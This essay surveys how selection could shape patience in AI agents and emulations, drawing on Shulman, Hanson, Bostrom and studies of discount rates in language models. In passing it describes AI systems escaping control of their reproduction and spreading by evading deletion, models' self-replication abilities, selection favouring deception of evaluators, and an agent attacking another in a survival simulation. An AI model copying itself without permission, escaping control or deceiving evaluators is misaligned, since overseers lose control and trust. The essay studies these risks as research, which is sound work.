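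A copy's own prospects may matter very little. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines emulations (uploads) that save their state when they are most productive. For each short task, the lineage starts a fresh copy from the saved state and deletes that copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour.

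Such a copy runs for an hour, but its lineage might last for centuries. The copy makes no copies of its own, much like a sterile worker ant whose colony reproduces through the queen. Selection acts on the saved original and favours whatever its copies do that helps the lineage. Suppose a copy can spend ten minutes of its hour writing notes that will save other copies two hours tomorrow. It will never benefit from the notes, but a lineage whose copies write them will outgrow one whose copies don't. Selection can therefore make short-lived copies act patiently, and an observer who looked only at how long each copy runs would predict far too much impatience.

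Shulman calls a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims a superorganism. Such a group could also limit its copying when fewer copies would earn it more. Suppose a lineage is the only supplier of some skill. With 200 copies, each earns two units more than it costs to run, for a total surplus of 400 units. With 400 copies, competition between them pushes earnings down to running costs and leaves nothing to invest. The lineage does better with 200 copies, provided that none multiplies without permission. Frequent deletion also helps maintain this limit, because the lineage can replace a copy before its loyalties drift.

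Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Copies that work briefly and then disappear also learn less, and a lineage may have no easy way to merge what different copies have learned on different jobs. Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits. An em could agree before it starts that its run will end when it can no longer pay. Each copy's saving matters more if copies have their own property and contracts than it would in a superorganism, where only the lineage's saving matters.

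Today the relevant unit is often the company. An AI company owns the model's weights and collects the revenue, so a model's success enriches the company, much as an indebted em's work enriches its lender. The company may spend the money on more copies of that model or on a successor with quite different attitudes. Any selection for saving would then act on the company's habits. *On Evolved Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, argues that selection works in much the same way on communities or work teams that reproduce as units. But selection among companies would be slower and depend more on luck, because there are far fewer companies able to train a model than there can be running copies of one, and companies don't reproduce exactly.

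### Different goals, the same savings

Selection can act on patience only if agents behave differently, and agents that plan well may behave the same even when their goals differ. Suppose one agent wants to have as many copies of itself as possible in 100 years, and another wants to have as many paintings as possible by then. Both should invest everything until that date, since a richer agent can buy more of either. If both earn 10 per cent a year, their shares of wealth don't change, and selection favours neither goal.

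A third agent wants paintings now and spends 3 per cent of its wealth on them every year. After a century it has about a twentieth as much wealth as each of the others. Selection here acts on when agents want things, regardless of what they want. The two patient agents save instrumentally, as a means to some other goal.

Animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals. They reproduce because their appetites lead them to, so selection has to act on those appetites. Human parents can plan, but they can't pass on their goals exactly. Software agents might be able to plan and also pass on their goals exactly, in which case goals that have nothing to do with reproduction could survive intense competition.

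But the date of a goal still matters, because the agent that sells everything to buy paintings in year 100 drops out of the competition, while an agent with a goal for year 200 keeps investing. Over a long enough time, selection would favour goals with no end date, perhaps including goals that agents postpone forever. The argument also depends on nearly perfect planning. An agent that sometimes fails to see how saving serves its distant goal will accumulate less than one that simply likes to save.

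Patient behaviour in an AI agent is poor evidence that selection shaped its time preference. The agent might save because its developers gave it a long-term project, even if patient and impatient variants never competed.

### Long views, coordination and limits on copying

Hanson expects actors with long views to dominate the world eventually, if competition lasts. In *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, he names unreliable planning as a main obstacle. Farmers learned to plan a year ahead, and modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years. But although a failed five-year plan may end a planner's career, the result of a fifty-year plan may come too late to affect the career of whoever made it.

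Hanson therefore wants better incentives for long-term forecasts, perhaps from prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He thinks this needs little coordination, since any firm, family or nation gains by learning to plan further ahead.

The best reply is that competition gives feedback on long plans slowly. It can reward a good fifty-year plan only after fifty years, so ten rounds of selection would take five centuries. In that time, rivals with five-year plans could go through a hundred rounds. Running the planners faster wouldn't help if they had to wait for events in the outside world. A long-term planner would also have to do well enough in the short term to stay in business.

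Nick Bostrom has been more worried about where competition leads. According to Shulman, Bostrom warned in 2004 that unrestrained evolution among emulations could eliminate much of what humans value, including happiness and humour. A single coordinating power, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could prevent this by controlling who reproduces. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could create a singleton through treaties, with joint teams of copies from each side inspecting everyone. Regularly restoring the inspectors to saved states would ease each side's fear that the inspectors might use what they learned to attack it.

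Hanson's *On Evolved Values* points out that if a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who influence the government or win its approval. Patience would then spread only if it helped agents do this. To stop selection altogether, the government would have to grant permission to copy without regard to any heritable trait, and resist pressure to change the rule.

A milder approach is to require agents to supply their copies with resources from their own holdings. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that if new agents draw on a common pool, those that reproduce most will multiply until resources run short. Parents who support their offspring from their own holdings can't multiply by using up everyone else's resources. Selection would still continue under this rule, which is the same one under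 which patient lineages came to own nearly everything.

Authorities could also ban copies that nobody has approved. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the researchers' warning that any imperfect control of AI reproduction will select for traits that help AI systems escape it. Imperfect control can still stop escaped agents from spreading. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself every 20 days on average, and the authorities delete each agent after an average of ten days. Each agent then leaves half a copy on average, and a typical escape dies out after producing about two agents, counting the original. A variant that stayed hidden for an average of 30 days would leave one and a half copies and could spread. Frequent escapes are dangerous because they give such a variant more chances to appear. While the variant was spreading, the standard model would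 predict a discount rate equal to its copying rate, or 5 per cent a day.

### Who decides which models to copy

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. AI development in 2025 and 2026 has been much closer to breeding, because developers decide which models to train, run and retire, and customers decide which ones to use.

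Control over reproduction is central to a dispute about whether natural selection applies to AI at all. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources, and *The Selfish Machine* was a reply. Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote it, argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it succeeds in deceiving anyone. The same reasoning applies to patience. A model might prefer 100 copies now to 200 next year, but it doesn't choose when it is copied or how many copies are made.

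Customers can still favour one kind of patience without meaning to. If they prefer models that stick with long projects, developers will run more copies of those models. But such a model is patient on its users' behalf and might have no preference about its own future copies. Owners who try to breed for patience by rewarding patient answers might also get models that only sound patient. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI system's fitness, selection favours deception as well as real ability.

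Models may not always need permission to copy themselves. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, found that leading models could do many of the separate steps involved in copying themselves to other machines but struggled with others. Models have improved a great deal since then. But these tests measure ability and don't compare how many copies patient and impatient models leave, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of selection on time preference.

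### Asking language models to wait

Researchers have measured time preference in language models much as psychologists measure it in people, by offering a choice between money now and more money later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models either $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now.

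GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward x after a delay d is worth

x/(1 + kd)

where a larger k means more impatience. Larger models generally fitted this curve better and a constant discount rate worse. The researchers left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis. Humans also tend to discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows. The standard evolutionary model predicts a constant rate for ageless agents that face constant growth and risk, so the language models' answers look more human than evolved.

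The most likely source of this pattern is human writing. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model explained that it had recognised a classic experiment and estimated a discount rate common among human subjects. Models' explanations of their own answers aren't always accurate, but this one fits the evidence. Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that overlapping training data makes the values of large models converge.

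Measured discount rates for language models have varied widely. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than humans, over delays from one month to 50 years. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls. The human discount rate, k, was about 0.013, and the questionnaire gives delays in days, so $100 in 100 days was worth about $43 now. With a k of 0.004, about a third of the human rate, it would be worth about $71.

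The models in the 2026 study were more patient than people but far from extremely patient. Their k was between an eighth and a third of the human figure, which means an initial discount rate of roughly 60 to 160 per cent a year. The two studies used different models and questions, so the change from steep to shallow discounting between them does not show that selection occurred.

Some models may not have a stable time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum could meet the deadline, but the model chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. In *Sparks of Rationality*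 (2026), most models did not respond to larger rewards and longer delays in the consistent way that discounting predicts.

Developers may also be able to set a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity as it ran, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. If owners can adjust patience this way, a change in patience between versions may be a design decision.

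The wording of a time-preference question affects whose patience it measures. *EconEvals* (2025) tells the model that it is choosing for a user, who can have $100 now or a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. A sensible answer depends on interest rates and the user's needs, not on the model's own future.

All these experiments offer money, whereas the evolutionary predictions are about copies or the resources to run them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about outcomes in which AI systems replicate. They scored each outcome by how similar the copies would be to the model and how much the outcome would help them reproduce, and found moderate agreement between these scores and the models' preferences. But they didn't ask the models to choose between copies now and copies later, and they measured stated preferences, which don't themselves produce copies.

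### Simulated agents that reproduce

A few simulations let language models reproduce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a grid where they could gather energy. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and making a new agent used 150. Agents that ran out of energy died. The instructions described these options without telling the agents to survive or reproduce.

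With plenty of energy available, the agents reproduced anyway and their numbers grew exponentially. Most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, while a substantial minority saved much more first. This resembles the choice in the evolutionary models between a copy now and a copy later. But all the agents ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and started with the same instructions, so the differences in timing did not come from heritable variants. If the savers had passed on their habit, under the standard model they would have lost ground, because deaths were rare and waiting only delayed growth.

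The agents' behaviour could also depend heavily on wording. In another test, where two agents were close to starvation and had no source of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. A preference that changes this much with wording is a weak basis for predicting behaviour over many generations.

Pilgrim and colleagues came closer to a real test of selection because their agents inherited altered versions of successful agents' instructions. In eight of ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from one founder. This happened in none of the ten comparison runs without selection. Selection can therefore act quickly on AI agents when experimenters supply the right conditions. But the agents couldn't spend their earnings on copies, so they never had to choose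 between copying now and copying later.

Average accuracy also rose in the comparison runs, from 38 to 67 per cent, even though agents there were replaced at random. With only ten runs this could be chance, but the model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to make them more careful. A rewriting model could likewise make agents more patient without selection, and anyone studying patience this way could mistake that for an effect of selection.

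Other simulations include some of the relevant conditions. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stop running when they use up their token budget, so they have a reason to save. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents lose 10 health points when they reproduce, but they have a maximum age of 20 time steps, so the results don't apply to agents that don't age.

A direct test could use Masumori and Ikegami's grid, if each agent inherited an instruction about how much energy to save before reproducing. Some of their experiments capped the population at 60 and allowed reproduction only below the cap, which is the software rule of refusing newcomers. If saving helped agents leave more offspring later, the evolutionary models predict that savers would do better under the cap than when the population could grow freely, as long as agents couldn't kill each other for energy.
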